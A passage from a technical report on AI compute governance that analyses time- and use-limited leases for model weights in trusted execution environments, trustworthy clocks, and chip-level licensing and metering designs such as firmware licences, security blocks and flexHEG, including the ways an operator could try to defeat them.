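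The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old lease, and the public key stops it from moving a lease to another copy. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a similar binding for models on personal computers and office workstations. Its licence token contains the key to the weights, encrypted so that only one device's TEE can recover it, so the token and the encrypted weights don't work on another machine.

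Counting both limits from the request also removes any benefit from delaying the lease. If the program started the countdown when the lease arrived, the operator could hold a 24-hour lease for a week and then deliver it. Because the countdown starts at *t*<sub>0</sub>, that lease would expire before it arrived.

This rule also works for sites without a network connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that a licence can be delivered on physical media. If a courier needs two days in each direction, a 30-day lease has 26 days left when it arrives. The program must then produce its next request at least four days before the lease ends.

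In Petrie's design, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A program in a TEE can do the same by keeping its lease only in memory. A restarted program then needs a new lease, and the operator has no saved lease to restore. However, a brief power cut during a long network outage keeps the model off until the network returns.

#### Why erasure matters, and how the operator can delay it

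If the weights stayed in memory after the lease ended, someone who later broke into the TEE could copy them. Erasing them immediately prevents this, but then a renewal that arrives even a minute late requires a new key release and reloading perhaps hundreds of gigabytes. A reasonable compromise is to stop answering requests as soon as the lease ends and erase the weights an hour later if no renewal has come.

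The custodian can't be sure that the erasure happens on time. The operator can pause the whole virtual machine just before the lease ends, which stops the program from erasing the weights and leaves them in encrypted memory. If the operator resumes it a month later, the program generates at most a token or so before its next check finds that the lease has expired. The custodian can therefore conclude from an expired lease that the copy can no longer do useful work, but not that its weights have been erased.

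### Three kinds of lease

The limits *L* and *A* can be used separately or together, and the custodian can also require approval for each request. The table assumes a server that processes 2,000 tokens a second at full speed.

| Lease | Use left after a decision to stop | Outage it survives | Needs a clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on every request | Requests in progress | None | No |
| Time limit: 24 hours, renewed hourly | 23 to 24 hours | At least 23 hours | Yes |
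| Use limit: one million tokens | At most one million tokens, or 500 seconds at full speed | Up to 500 seconds at full speed, longer at lower speeds | No |

A check on every request, which AIGovTool probably used, stops the model fastest. But if the program checks only when it accepts a request, it will finish that request even after the custodian has decided to stop. An agent working on a long task might generate 300,000 tokens in a single request, which takes 100 minutes at 50 tokens a second. To avoid this delay, the program needs to check again at intervals while it generates.

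With a time limit, the custodian doesn't need a report from the machine to know that the model has stopped. Provided the TEE and its clock are sound, the model will stop within 24 hours of the last request the custodian approved, whatever the operator does. However, a time limit alone doesn't restrict how much the operator uses the model before then. At full speed, the server in the example could process another 173 million tokens in 24 hours.

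A use limit caps that amount directly. One million tokens at 2,000 tokens a second last

1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500 seconds,

or a little over eight minutes. The program only has to count, so the operator can't extend the lease by tampering with a clock. But an operator that leaves the model idle can save the million tokens for later. If the custodian decides in January to withdraw the model, the operator could keep the machine running and use the remaining tokens in June.

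Combining the two limits removes most of these weaknesses. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a signed licence that contains a model's identity, a compute budget, a time window and a policy. The device halts when either the budget or the window runs out.

For example, the custodian could issue 24-hour leases with a limit of 20 million tokens and renew them hourly. A quiet site that averages 200 tokens a second uses about 17 million tokens a day, so it can keep running through a 23-hour outage. A site running at full speed uses 7.2 million tokens an hour, so it never reaches the limit while renewals arrive. If the custodian stops renewing and the operator runs the model at full speed, the tokens last at most 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Any tokens the operator saves expire within a day.

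### Stopping quickly or surviving outages

Suppose a lease lasts *L* hours and the program renews it every *R* hours. At any moment during normal operation, between *L* − *R* and *L* hours remain. The model is therefore certain to survive an outage of *L* − *R* hours, and it may run for up to *L* hours after a decision to stop:

guaranteed outage tolerance = *L* − *R*

longest possible delay before shutdown = *L*

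The delay between refusing a lease and stopping the model can never be shorter than the network outage the model tolerates. If the operator hides the custodian's refusal, the program receives nothing, just as it would if a cable broke. A program that keeps running for 23 hours after a cable breaks will therefore also run for 23 hours after a hidden refusal. A custodian that wants to be able to stop the model within an hour has to accept that an hour-long network failure will stop it too.

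Renewing leases more often protects against longer outages without slowing the shutdown. A 24-hour lease renewed every 12 hours is certain to survive only a 12-hour outage. Hourly renewal raises this to 23 hours, and renewal every five minutes brings it close to 24. The custodian can also make outages rarer by running lease servers in several places and arranging a second route to the site. Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand in an emergency, and recommends licences that last for days to leave time for this.

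The right lease length depends on what the custodian fears. If the custodian is mainly worried about an unpaid bill, a week's delay does little harm. If someone might use the model to attack computer networks, 24 hours may be far too long. But a hospital that depends on the model for urgent work might reasonably refuse a lease that expires after eight minutes without a connection.

Most commercial software leases are long because vendors use them to protect revenue. According to GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period*, customers can choose a lease of 7 to 54 days, with a default of 21. Under NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that loses contact with its cloud licence server has seven days by default before its performance drops. NVIDIA enforces this in ordinary software, without a TEE, so it is a precedent for the lease schedule but not for secure enforcement.

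Even the party that issues a lease has to wait for it to end. NVIDIA (2025) warns that if a customer switches off virtual machines without shutting them down properly, the machines' licences remain in use for seven days. A site that does this often can run out of licences, and NVIDIA's solution is to shorten the lease.

A custodian should also be careful about letting the operator's site issue its own leases. NVIDIA offers a licence server that customers can run themselves, authorised by files that are valid for three years. If a custodian copied that arrangement, the local server could keep renewing 24-hour leases until its own authorisation expired, delaying shutdown by up to three years.

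The custodian can change the length of later leases as the risk changes, for instance from 24 hours to one hour. If the operator refuses to deliver the shorter lease, the program can run only until the old one expires. The tighter rule therefore takes effect within 24 hours.

### Where the program gets the time

An operator could extend a time-limited lease by moving the clock back. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists evading credential expiry among the known attacks on time in TEEs. The program can get trustworthy time from the custodian's signed timestamps or from a protected counter in the processor, and it often needs both.

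#### Signed timestamps

To get the date, the program sends a nonce, and the custodian signs it together with the current time *T*. The signature proves that *T* is genuine, but the operator can delay the reply, so the true time may be later than *T* when the reply arrives.

Ordinary computers correct for this with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer records when it sends its message (*T*<sub>1</sub>) and when it receives the answer (*T*<sub>4</sub>). The time server records when the message arrives (*T*<sub>2</sub>) and when the answer leaves (*T*<sub>3</sub>). The computer then corrects its clock by

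*θ* = (*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub> − *T*<sub>4</sub>) / 2.

The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the operator delays only the reply by an hour, *T*<sub>4</sub> is an hour late and *θ* falls by 30 minutes. An accurate clock would then move back by 30 minutes, and a lease with a fixed end date would last 30 minutes longer.

A lease program can avoid the assumption. The custodian must have signed *T* between the request and the reply, so the true time on arrival lies between *T* and *T* + (*T*<sub>4</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>). The program should take the later value, so that any delay the operator adds makes the lease end sooner.

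This calculation requires a reliable way to measure the interval between *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>4</sub>. Without one, a signed timestamp shows only that the time is at least *T*, and the operator can withhold every later timestamp. Bettinger and colleagues describe an earlier system, T3E, that addresses this by limiting how many times the program can use each timestamp, which in effect turns the time limit into a use limit.

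#### Protected counters

The earlier problems with metering run time in SGX enclaves also affect leases, because the host can alter what an enclave reads from the processor's time-stamp counter, a register that rises at a fixed rate. Newer enclaves can read the counter without going through the host's software, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, notes that a compromised operating system can still tamper with it.

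A separate chip doesn't necessarily solve the problem. T3E gets the time from a TPM, and Bettinger and colleagues report that an attacker can misconfigure some TPMs to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slow extreme, a 24-hour lease would last about 35.6 hours.

Confidential virtual machines, which large models need anyway, have better clocks. Intel's TDX gives each one a virtual counter. According to Intel's specification, quoted in the Linux developers' discussion *x86/tdx*, the TDX module checks that the host has not changed the underlying adjustment before it lets the virtual machine continue. AMD's equivalent, Secure TSC, prevents a malicious hypervisor from making time appear to run backwards or far too fast (Dadhania, 2023, *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*).

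These counters measure elapsed time, which is all the lease protocol above requires. The program reads the counter at *t*<sub>0</sub> and again before each token, and stops when the difference reaches *L*. It needs the date only if the lease has a calendar deadline, in which case it can obtain one signed timestamp at startup and use the counter from then on.

#### When the clock may be wrong

A fail-closed program ends the lease early whenever the time is in doubt. Linux already does something similar on AMD's processors. A change by Dadhania (2025), in *x86/sev*, terminates a virtual machine with Secure TSC if the hypervisor intercepts its reads of the time-stamp counter, because the machine can then no longer rely on the value.

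Small errors require a safety margin instead. Another change by Dadhania in *x86/sev* corrects the counter's reported frequency, which typically differs from the true one by about 0.2 percent. That difference adds up to nearly three minutes over 24 hours, so a program without the correction could end its lease three minutes early to be safe.

Ending leases early can give new power to an intruder, though not to a hostile operator, who can switch the machine off anyway. Bettinger and colleagues criticise Triad, an earlier system in which a group of enclaves share the time and each adopts the fastest clock it sees. One compromised machine could push all the others' clocks far into the future. If their leases depended on those clocks, an intruder on a single machine could end every lease in the group.

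*TriHaRd* lets enclaves compare clocks with each other but adjust them only to an outside time server. An enclave that fails the comparison stops providing the time. With 2*f* + 1 machines, the scheme tolerates up to *f* hostile ones. A custodian can't rely on an honest majority, because a single operator could own all the machines. The protected counter in a confidential virtual machine is a better basis for a lease, because it doesn't depend on who owns the other machines.

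### Slowing the model down or stopping part of its use

A lease can set limits on use as well as grant permission to run. The custodian can lower the token allowance, cap tokens per second, exclude a customer or withdraw one version of the model. It can therefore respond to a late payment or a suspicious pattern of use without cutting off every user.

NVIDIA's licensing of virtual GPUs shows how throttling can work. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine without a licence starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs, slow down. After 24 hours, CUDA stops working. In NVIDIA's newer scheme for AI software, computing performance drops to an idle level after a grace period and returns in full as soon as the machine obtains a licence.

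The guide's grace period starts when the virtual machine boots, so an operator might get another 20 minutes by rebooting. Petrie's allowance starts at zero because this loophole, though tolerable when selling software, would be serious in an off-switch.

Petrie and colleagues suggest softening the shutdown differently. When a licence lapses, the device could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a small set of uses that nobody can revoke. This protects the operator from an arbitrary shutdown. A leased model might, for instance, keep running indefinitely at one percent of its normal speed. In the example above, that is 20 tokens a second, or about 1.7 million a day. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a flaw in the baseline would be hard to fix, because nobody could reliably force users to install an update. If the custodian wants to be able to stop the model completely, the reduced service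 must have an end date too.

To stop one customer, the program has to identify who sent each request. This is difficult when the operator manages the user accounts, because the operator can send a suspended customer's prompts under another customer's name. The restriction works better if each customer signs requests with a key that the operator doesn't hold. Even then, a customer in good standing could pass answers on to the suspended one.

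Stopping one model version is simpler because each lease names the model's hash. The custodian can refuse to renew only the old version's leases, which gives an operator that wants uninterrupted service a reason to install the new version before its last lease for the old one ends.

All these restrictions face the same delay as a complete shutdown. An operator will deliver a more generous lease immediately but can withhold a stricter one until the old lease runs out. The custodian should therefore put any automatic slowdown into the original lease, for example by halving the permitted speed after six hours without a renewal.

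### What is switched off

When a lease ends, one protected copy of the model stops running on one set of hardware. Any other protected copies run until their own leases end, so the custodian has to refuse to renew every lease to stop them all. The hardware still works, and the operator can restart it with a different model.

The lease has no effect on a copy of the weights obtained elsewhere, whether by breaking into the custodian's servers or by extracting the weights from another TEE. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that hardware protection in general secures the environment in which a model runs and cannot prevent misuse once the model is outside it. As an additional safeguard, the paper proposes making the model itself unable to function properly without authorisation, which would address leaked copies.

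The custodian also cannot stop the operator from switching to a similar model with openly available weights. The shutdown therefore removes a capability only if no open model can do the same task, and otherwise the operator just loses some convenience.

The model's earlier output also remains. Programs it wrote keep running, and anyone who saved its answers can use them or train another model on them. If the leased model was controlling an agent, the software that carries out the agent's actions usually runs outside the TEE, so it may finish a task the model started or continue with another model. A custodian worried about agents would therefore need separate controls on what they can access.

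### How suspension works when the provider runs the machines

Commercial AI services can suspend a customer without any of this machinery. Every request reaches the provider's servers, so the provider can reject the next one. It doesn't have to rely on the customer to deliver a message or wait for a lease to run out.

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy lists this kind of control as E7, "Inference-time off-switch and kill-chain". It covers four actions: slowing access after misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari finds that the four providers in the study have each implemented E7 in part:

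- Anthropic's usage policy provides for throttling, then suspension, then termination of access.
- OpenAI announces the retirement of a model by email and on a public page, and gives customers time to move.
- Amazon's Bedrock service follows Amazon's standard procedures for retiring services, with notice to customers and help with migration.
- Google follows similar procedures, and has specific rules for giving and revoking consent to use certain advanced models.

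None of these examples is a procedure for shutting down an entire platform. The other three actions are routine, and providers can adjust them precisely using the rate limits they already have for billing and capacity. According to Ansari's figures, Anthropic allows customers 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its highest. Moving a customer from the highest tier to the lowest would cut its limit by a factor of 80 without any new software.

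Ansari rates E7 as deployable now, but only against misbehaving users and only if the deployer, the party that runs the model, cooperates. When a model is offered through an API, the deployer is usually the provider, which wants the switch to work. When a custodian leases out its model, the operator becomes the deployer and may want the switch to fail, so an account suspension that the operator administers offers little protection.

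The rating also falls when an adversary can retrain the model. Ansari considers E7 only partly adequate if that adversary is moderately capable, and inadequate if they are highly capable. These ratings assume that the control depends on the model's own behaviour, and Ansari notes that controls outside the model may hold up better. A lease is such a control, because the program that checks it is separate from the weights. Even if the custodian lets the operator fine-tune the model inside the TEE, the retrained version still needs a lease.

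## Meters and off-switches built into the chip

A lease doesn't stop the operator from using its GPUs to run an open model or a stolen copy of the leased one. A switch built into the processor would prevent both, because it stops or slows every program the chip runs.

The same breadth makes a chip-level switch a poor tool for most custodians, because a custodian in a dispute over one model has no good reason, and normally no right, to shut down the operator's other work. Most of the designs below are meant for governments, which might want to disable smuggled chips or prevent a secret training run. The designers call the permission a licence, which works much like a lease but applies to a chip instead of a model.

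*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies three parts of any such scheme: a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that measures the work, and a throttle that acts when the licence runs out.

### Offline licensing through a firmware update

The think tanks RAND and CNAS (2024) proposed offline licensing, under which an AI chip works only while it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a firmware update could add to chips already sold.

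The licence is a small file that states a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The regulator signs it. The chip then does the following:

1. At startup, a security feature called Secure Boot checks that the chip maker signed the firmware and that the version is not too old.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
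3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number as used and adds the cycles to the meter. If not, the chip refuses to compute and asks for a licence.
4. The meter counts down with the chip's clock. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, that lasts

10<sup>15</sup> / (1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 670,000 seconds,

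or nearly eight days. The clock ticks whether or not the chip has much to do, so this is close to a time limit. Petrie chose cycles because the aim was only to turn chips on or off, because every AI chip can count them, and because a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it can compare to detect tampering.

#### The memory for used licences

The chip must keep a record of used licences that survives a loss of power, or its owner could load the same one again. Petrie suggests storing this record in eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year working life needs licences that last at least 18 days each. With 30 fuses, each licence has to last two months. The number of spare fuses therefore limits how quickly a regulator could stop a chip by refusing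 the next licence.

Petrie also describes a version without this limit. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random request that the regulator signs, much as in the lease protocol for a model, so the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

An owner could also save licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator can refuse to grant new licences until it receives an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

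#### How soon it could work

According to Petrie, NVIDIA's description of the H100 implies that it already has the necessary security features, although the amount of spare memory is unclear. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. That was probably harder, because the chip had to recognise the kind of work it was doing.

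These estimates cover the engineering, not whether the chip maker would agree to do it. Secure Boot accepts only firmware the chip maker has signed, so nobody else can install the meter. Owners of chips already sold would also have to accept the update. Petrie suggests requiring them to by law, or making acceptance a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

#### Slowing a chip to one percent

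RAND's version slows an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its computing performance instead of halting it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 unlicensed GPUs would together still do the work of 100 licensed ones.

A throttle that capped only arithmetic at 1 percent would not slow a language model generating text for a single conversation. The earlier calculation showed that a GPU doing this uses at most 0.8 percent of its arithmetic capacity, because it spends most of its time reading weights from memory. The cap would mainly slow training, long prompts and servers with many simultaneous users. To slow all inference, the throttle would also have to restrict memory transfers, which O'Gara and colleagues include among the possible targets.

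#### Intel On Demand, the commercial precedent

RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which was already on sale for Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could unlock extra features with a one-time licence or pay according to metered use. The features included SGX, the enclave technology that AIGovTool used.

Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes how a customer installed a licence on a processor. The customer read the processor's identity number and entered it with an authorisation code on a website, which generated an activation key for that processor. A customer with several keys had to install them in the order of purchase and then turn the server off and on. The customer could also upload a report of the processor's current configuration. For the metered option, Intel documented a "meter certificate" in its public code repository, next to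 the certificate that records which features are active.

On Demand already had keys tied to one chip, a fixed order of installation and a certificate for the meter. But a customer who bought no licence still had a working processor without the extra features, and the one-time licences never expired. On Demand shows that a manufacturer can deliver licences to individual chips, but not that an off-switch would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

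HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the scheme was unpopular and is missing from the newer Xeon 6 processors. Intel archived the repository in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* concludes from this and the loss of software support that Intel has abandoned the project.

### Embedded security blocks

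A firmware switch depends on very few checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which someone loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment Secure Boot checks the signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed, and the altered firmware can then ignore the licence.

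Petrie's 2025 design repeats the licence check thousands of times across the chip. Each "security block" is a small circuit that controls one simple function the chip can't do without, such as an addition or the routing of data. The block holds an allowance *a*, which follows four rules:

- When the chip powers on, *a* = 0.
- A valid licence for *L* operations raises *a* to *a* + *L*.
- Each operation that the block permits lowers *a* by 1.
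- When *a* = 0, the block stops performing its function.

If some blocks run out, the chip's calculations go wrong, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits around them.

#### Inside a block

To request a licence, the block creates a 128-bit nonce with a random number generator. The generator contains a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1 at slightly irregular intervals. One published design needs only about 70 transistors.

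The nonce must never repeat, or an old licence would work again. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each use two licences per block per day for five years. Together they use about 3.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> licences. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is

3.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> / 2<sup>128</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−25</sup>.

The licensing authority signs the nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. The signature method is ECDSA, which is in wide use. A compact ECDSA circuit has about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block, so 10,000 blocks need

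10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> transistors.

An H100 has 8 × 10<sup>10</sup>, so the blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the chip.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against side channels, such as leaks through power use. Side channels matter little for the main design, because a block that only checks signatures holds no secret to leak. Protection against voltage attacks would still take space, but even if it doubled the size of each block, all the blocks together would take up only 1 percent of the chip.

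Owners may find the communication between the chip and the authority harder to accept. At 16 bytes per nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks sends 160 kilobytes of random-looking data for each renewal. Petrie acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres might worry about secrets leaving the site this way. A flaw in the blocks could also disable chips that have valid licences.

#### Blocks that rely on different methods

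Petrie suggests building several kinds of block into each chip, so that one discovery can't defeat them all. Some would replace the random generator with a permanent licence counter. Others would use shared secret keys in case quantum computers break ECDSA.

A third kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. After 100 monthly licences an attacker may have seen half the bits, leaving about 25 unknown bits among the 50 that a new nonce selects. Guessing them takes about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or roughly a year at one per second.

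That estimate is for an average nonce. If the block lets its owner discard a nonce and request another every second, an attacker can wait for an easy one. About one nonce in 6,500 involves 12 or fewer unknown bits, which take at most 4,096 guesses. The attack would then take about three hours instead of a year, so the block would also have to limit how often its owner can request a new nonce.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

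Counting operations and stopping at zero is a simple rule. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a processor on the device that could enforce many different rules, such as a limit on the size of a computation, and accept new ones without new hardware. It also required that nobody could bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. The resulting design is called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

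FlexHEG has two main parts: a "guarantee processor" that observes the AI chip and applies the rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the chip from physical interference. In the strongest version, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or through a buffer it can read. The interlock can count and inspect this traffic, and it can stop the chip by withholding data. It treats the AI chip as a black box, so it doesn't rely on the chip to report its own work.

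If sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion, the device can erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to disable it. A charged capacitor can send excessive voltage through critical parts, or the chip can permanently change thousands of tiny connections that must be in a particular state for it to work. A more experimental method ignites a thin layer of reactive material on the chip.

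The interlock has to keep up with the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3 trillion bytes a second with its memory, 900 billion with neighbouring GPUs and 128 billion with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne also want to encrypt data that leaves the enclosure, at a cost of about 75 operations per byte. For the links between GPUs, this comes to

900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3 percent

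of an H100's computing power. Encrypting the traffic to memory would take about 11 percent, and encrypting the connection to the server about 0.5 percent. Dedicated circuits could reduce these costs. Ansari considers the effect of an interlock on performance an open engineering question.

#### Adding flexHEG to existing servers

Building the guarantee processor into new chips gives the best security but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if manufacturers had begun when the estimate appeared in April 2025, flexHEG chips would displace the older ones at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

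A faster option is to replace the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Data centre owners can already buy this part from different manufacturers, and it handles the traffic between servers that a large training run depends on. It is less useful for metering a leased model. If the model fits on the eight GPUs in one server, most of the work stays inside that server, and little more than the prompts and answers passes through the controller.

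The controller could get more information by reading the GPU's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from doing this. A custodian needs that mode to protect the weights, so this kind of retrofit would conflict with the TEE unless NVIDIA changed it.

### Performance counters with a limit

The cheapest design reuses the performance counters that GPUs such as the H100 already have. According to Ansari, RAND suggested adding logic that compares these counters with limits set by a licence and acts when a counter reaches its limit.

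The counters help programmers find out why software is slow, so users can control and reset them. A limit based on such a counter would be worthless, because the operator could reset the count. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose "secure meters", which nobody can reset except under permitted conditions, such as a licence renewal. The total also has to survive a power cut. The chip could save it to permanent memory once an hour and use a capacitor to power a final save when the power fails. Without a capacitor, it could save less often and round the total up at each restart.

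The counters also need units large enough to prevent overflow. A 64-bit counter that recorded every operation would overflow after about five hours at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it counted in millions of operations, it would last almost 600 years.

What the limit counts determines how quickly it stops a language model. The 100-GPU site in the earlier example uses about 2 percent of its arithmetic capacity. If a regulator grants as many operations as those GPUs could perform in one day at full speed, the site can run for 43 days. An allowance counted in clock cycles would run out in about a day. Security blocks that control arithmetic have the same weakness as a limit on operations. Memory transfers would be a better measure of inference activity.

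### How the four designs compare

| Design | What it measures or sees | Existing chips | Main points of failure | Resistance to physical tampering | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Clock cycles | Yes, with the chip maker's help | Secure Boot, the memory for used licences | Low | Published design |
| Security blocks | Operations at thousands of points | No | A flaw shared by all blocks | High in theory, because an attacker must defeat most blocks | Published design |
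| FlexHEG | Traffic into and out of the chip | Partly | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | High in theory, but depends on the enclosure | Published design and a prototype that measures power |
| Limited counters | Operations, memory and network traffic | Counters exist, limits do not | The firmware that controls the counters | Low | Existing counters, proposed limits |

All four designs also fail if someone steals the private key that signs the licences.

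Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware mechanisms and rates their readiness on four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. On-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing are all rated as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and companies may have made progress in private. Neither the security blocks nor flexHEG had been manufactured or tested against physical attack.

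Ansari favours adapting the existing counters for use within one country, where operators mostly cooperate. Ansari prefers the enclosed guarantee processor for agreements between rival states, because designers can concentrate their defences on one boundary. Security blocks are spread over the chip and have no such boundary, but an attacker has to defeat far more of them.

#### Development times

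Ansari reports CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take about 4 more years. If the work started in December 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Gomes notes that older chips would keep running throughout that time with few or no guarantees.

A delay might also make the mechanisms harder to require. A few companies now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a handful of governments could insist on a new design. Ansari expects this advantage to weaken between about 2032 and 2036 as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models on scattered hardware.

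#### Prototypes

The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements can show that a chip is busy and give some idea of the type of work it is doing, but a device that only measures power can't stop that work.

The closest working hardware published since Ansari's survey is a gate for small embedded chips. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, built it in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Normally, software starts a job on an accelerator by writing instructions into its registers one at a time, and the accelerator runs whatever it finds there. WADJET puts a gate in between:

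1. A separate authority encrypts and authenticates a complete job of 12 register entries, together with a sequence number.
2. The gate holds the job back until it has checked all of it.
3. It accepts the job only if the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before, and marks the job as used.
4. The gate writes the entries into the accelerator itself, with the start command last.

In a test with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved that the release path in the circuit's source code works correctly for all inputs. The accelerator needed no changes.

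WADJET shows that a small circuit can enforce approval job by job, but it is far from an off-switch for a data centre. It delays each job by about ten microseconds, and one pass through the test model takes 210 jobs, adding roughly two milliseconds per pass. This matters little on a slow embedded chip, but a server that produces a token every 20 milliseconds would lose about a tenth of its speed with the same number of jobs and the same delay. El-Hadedy also assumes that attackers can't reset or reconfigure the chip, and excludes physical attacks.

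The meter could also sit outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, using optical splitters on the cables and timestamped hashes. Most of the parts are already in commercial use, but the complete system is still a concept. The volume of data looks manageable, since a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. Such a recorder could work with existing GPUs, but it does not include an off-switch.

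### Linking the chip's meter to the model's meter

A chip-level meter can count operations, but the numbers the chip multiplies don't identify the model. By the 2*N* rule, a model with 100 billion active parameters performs as many operations on 1 billion tokens as a model with 10 billion active parameters performs on 10 billion tokens. The meter shows the same total for both, and part of a training run could also produce that total.

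Comparing several counters can reveal the type of work a chip is doing. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. Nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would only identify training, but a custodian needs to know whether the model was its own.

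WADJET has a similar gap. An approved job specifies the memory address of the weights, but the gate doesn't check which weights are stored there. Hostile software could put a different model at the same address, and the gate would still release the job. El-Hadedy leaves protecting that data to other systems.

A program in a TEE has the missing information. It knows the hash of the model and the number of tokens, but not what the chip did before the program started or after it stopped. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving programs in TEEs access to secure meters. For a leased model, the combined record could work like this:

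1. When the program starts, it reads the meter on each GPU and includes the readings in its first usage record.
2. Every hour it reads the meters again and signs the new readings together with its token counts.
3. The custodian estimates the number of operations from the tokens and compares it with the increase on the meters.
4. After a restart, the program compares the new readings with the last ones it recorded. The difference shows how much work the GPUs did in between.

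The earlier sample record listed 8.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> estimated operations in an hour. If the GPUs' meters rose by 9 × 10<sup>18</sup>, attention and rejected draft tokens could easily explain the difference. A rise of 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> would mean the GPUs had done six times as much work as the program reported. In that case, either the token meter missed some of the work or another program used the chips.

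The operator might object to the comparison after a restart, because it reveals how much unrelated work the same GPUs did overnight. A custodian has little claim to that information, though an outside auditor might have one. The program could encrypt those readings so that only the auditor can decrypt them.

Current NVIDIA GPUs can't produce such a record because their performance counters are off in confidential mode. A future chip could let only the approved program read the counters and release only hourly totals, but the chip maker would have to build in that access rule. Hourly totals would reveal much less than the rapid readings that side-channel attacks rely on.

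The two switches could work together. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator renew a chip's licence only after receiving evidence that the chip's recent use followed the rules. The regulator could, for instance, require an attestation that an approved program is running on that chip. But the operator could then obtain the licence, shut down the approved program and spend the remaining allowance on another model. To prevent this, the chip would have to reset its allowance to zero whenever the approved program ends, as the security blocks do when the power goes off. Petrie proposes a more direct solution as future work, in which a licence permits computation only with particular weights and the blocks sign a log of what they allowed.

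## What an attested usage report proves

Suppose a custodian receives a signed usage record with a single claim: this machine served 40 million tokens with model M on Tuesday. The signature is valid, and the hash chain shows that no earlier record is missing. The record supports only some of the six conclusions a reader might draw from it.

| Conclusion | What supports it | What else has to hold |
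|---|---|---|
| Approved code on a genuine chip produced the record | Remote attestation and the manufacturer's certificates | Nobody has forged the attestation, and the measurement covers every setting that matters |
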